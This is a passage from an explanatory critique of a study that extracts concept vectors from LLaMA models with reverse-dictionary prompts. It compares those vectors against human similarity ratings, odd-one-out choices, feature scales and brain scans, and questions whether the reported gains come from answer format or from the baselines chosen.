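Xu and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations lead the models to construct representations that are useful for commonsense reasoning. But the sample answers suggest that the demonstrations may simply get the models to give an answer without extra text. Asked for a sport that needs a lot of equipment, LLaMA2-13B gave answers like "sailing This popular sport can be extremely expensive" with the plain prompt, and answers like "golf" and "tennis" after the demonstrations. Sailing is a good answer, but the added sentence prevents an exact match.

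The last two columns support this reading. The WordNet measure breaks each answer into words and looks for words with the right meaning, so extra text lowers the score less. On this measure, the demonstrations did not improve the top answer of any of the three models. They still improved the full list of ten (from 25.9 to 37.6 for LLaMA2-13B), but short answers have an advantage there too. "Golf" can easily appear 20 times in 100 attempts and rise to the top of the ranking, while a rambling answer about golf will probably never be repeated word for word.

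The researchers do not claim that reverse-dictionary demonstrations are better than other prompts designed for the task. They did not try word-repetition demonstrations, which would also have shown the models that a short answer follows the arrow. After repetition demonstrations, a model might just copy the question, so pairs such as "France ⇒ Paris" would be a useful second control. If these pairs raised the score as much as descriptions did, there would be no reason to attribute the gain to conceptual inference.

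### Which things are alike?

The comparisons with people use human judgments rather than benchmarks. SimLex-999 contains people's ratings of similarity in meaning for 999 word pairs. Cups and mugs are similar in this sense, while coffee and cups are only associated. In 2025 Xu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions of the words and checked whether the similarities among its vectors ranked the pairs in the same order as people did.

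The researchers also used people's judgments about photographs of the THINGS objects. Each person saw three objects and chose the odd one out. To predict the choice, the researchers found the two objects with the most similar vectors and picked the third.

| Vectors | SimLex-999 (rank correlation) | Odd one out (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B, from descriptions | 0.776 | 52.41% |
| DeConf, one vector per word sense | 0.513 | 49.71% |
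| FastText, one vector per word | 0.464 | 43.49% |

People do not always agree about the odd one out, so even a perfect predictor would reach only about 67.67%. Guessing would be right a third of the time. LLaMA3-70B therefore got 56% of the way from guessing to the ceiling:

(52.41 − 33.33) / (67.67 − 33.33) = 0.56

By the same calculation, DeConf got 48% of the way and FastText 30%. Much of the advantage over FastText therefore seems to come from information about which sense of a word is meant.

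LLaMA3-70B's lead is much larger on SimLex-999 than on MTurk-771, where people rated how related two words are. There it nearly tied with FastText, scoring 0.755 to FastText's 0.753. Word vectors are learned from which words appear near each other, so they would be expected to capture association. A dictionary definition usually starts with the kind of thing a word refers to, which is what judgments of similarity depend on. Some of LLaMA3-70B's advantage on SimLex-999 may therefore come from having definitions to work with. But DeConf draws on WordNet too and did much worse, so access to a dictionary doesn't fully explain the result.

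### Colour and texture

LLaMA3-70B's vectors failed most often when people had chosen by appearance. Someone looking at photographs of a lemon, a rubber duck and an oven glove might pair the lemon with the duck because both are yellow. Xu and colleagues used an existing analysis that divides the human choices into 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "yellow". The seven dimensions with the highest failure rates were all colours, followed by textures and shapes.

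People in this study saw the objects, while the model got definitions, which often leave out colour. Part of the gap could therefore come from the test materials, and asking people to choose from the definitions alone would show how much. But other results suggest that the model's knowledge itself is weaker. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found that classifiers could use a model's vectors to predict an object's category and general facts about it more easily than how it looks. A different team, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), reached a similar conclusion for about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They found that models trained only on text resemble people on aspects of meaning that do not involve the senses or movement, but differ from them on those that do.

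Adding pictures to the training data may not be a simple remedy. In the study by Studdiford and colleagues, models trained on images matched people's similarity judgments no better than models trained without them, and slightly worse once the researchers controlled for other differences between models. They measured similarity in general, so the image-trained models could still have been better on colour.

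### Size, speed and brain scans

Similarity is a single number, but people also compare things along particular scales. A cheetah ranks near the top of the animals for speed and in the middle for size. Xu and colleagues tested 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals by size or clothing by age. They gave LLaMA3-70B two examples from the extremes and subtracted one vector from the other to get a direction:

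size direction = h(whale) − h(ant)

The researchers then ordered the other animals by how their vectors compared with this direction. The correlation between this order and people's ratings was above 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations, with a median of 0.817. When they left out the two extreme examples, the median was still 0.795. The weakest result was for clothing ordered by age.

These are strong results, but they are only loosely connected to the reverse-dictionary task, because the experiments prompted the model for a rating, not a word. They are evidence that the model encodes how big animals are and can organise its vectors by size when the prompt requires it. The vector that comes before "whale" in a reverse-dictionary prompt may not contain the same information in a form that is as easy to extract. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because it used GloVe, another set of fixed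 word vectors, and took its directions from pairs of opposites such as "big" and "small", with no examples from the category.

For the last comparison, Xu and colleagues used brain scans of three people who had looked at 8,740 pictures of 720 objects over 12 sessions. They fitted a linear equation for each small region of the brain:

response to object c = h_c · w + b

They fitted w and b on some of the objects and predicted the responses to the rest. The predictions were better than chance across much of the visual system, particularly in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. There were only three participants, but each supplied a great deal of data, and the pattern was similar in all three.

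Vectors derived from people's odd-one-out choices explained much of the same brain activity as LLaMA3-70B's vectors. LLaMA3-70B's vectors added a little in the higher visual areas, which respond to kinds of object. The vectors from human choices added more in the early visual areas, which process features such as edges and colour. This is consistent with the model's failures on appearance. FastText added almost nothing to what LLaMA3-70B's vectors explained.

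The equation can use whatever information in the vectors is useful, so any vectors that separate animals, food and tools will predict brain areas that respond differently to those categories. This result therefore doesn't show that the model and the brain work alike.

The main baselines in all these human comparisons are word embeddings, which come from much smaller and older systems than LLaMA3-70B. Beating them shows that a large language model contains more information about objects than FastText does, which could be true whether the model is naming a described object or repeating a word. In the 2024 categorisation test, vectors from word repetition did better than FastText in most of the models. The human ratings, odd-one-out choices and brain scans are public, so researchers could run LLaMA3-70B on repetition prompts such as "crepe ⇒ crepe" and test the resulting vectors the same way.
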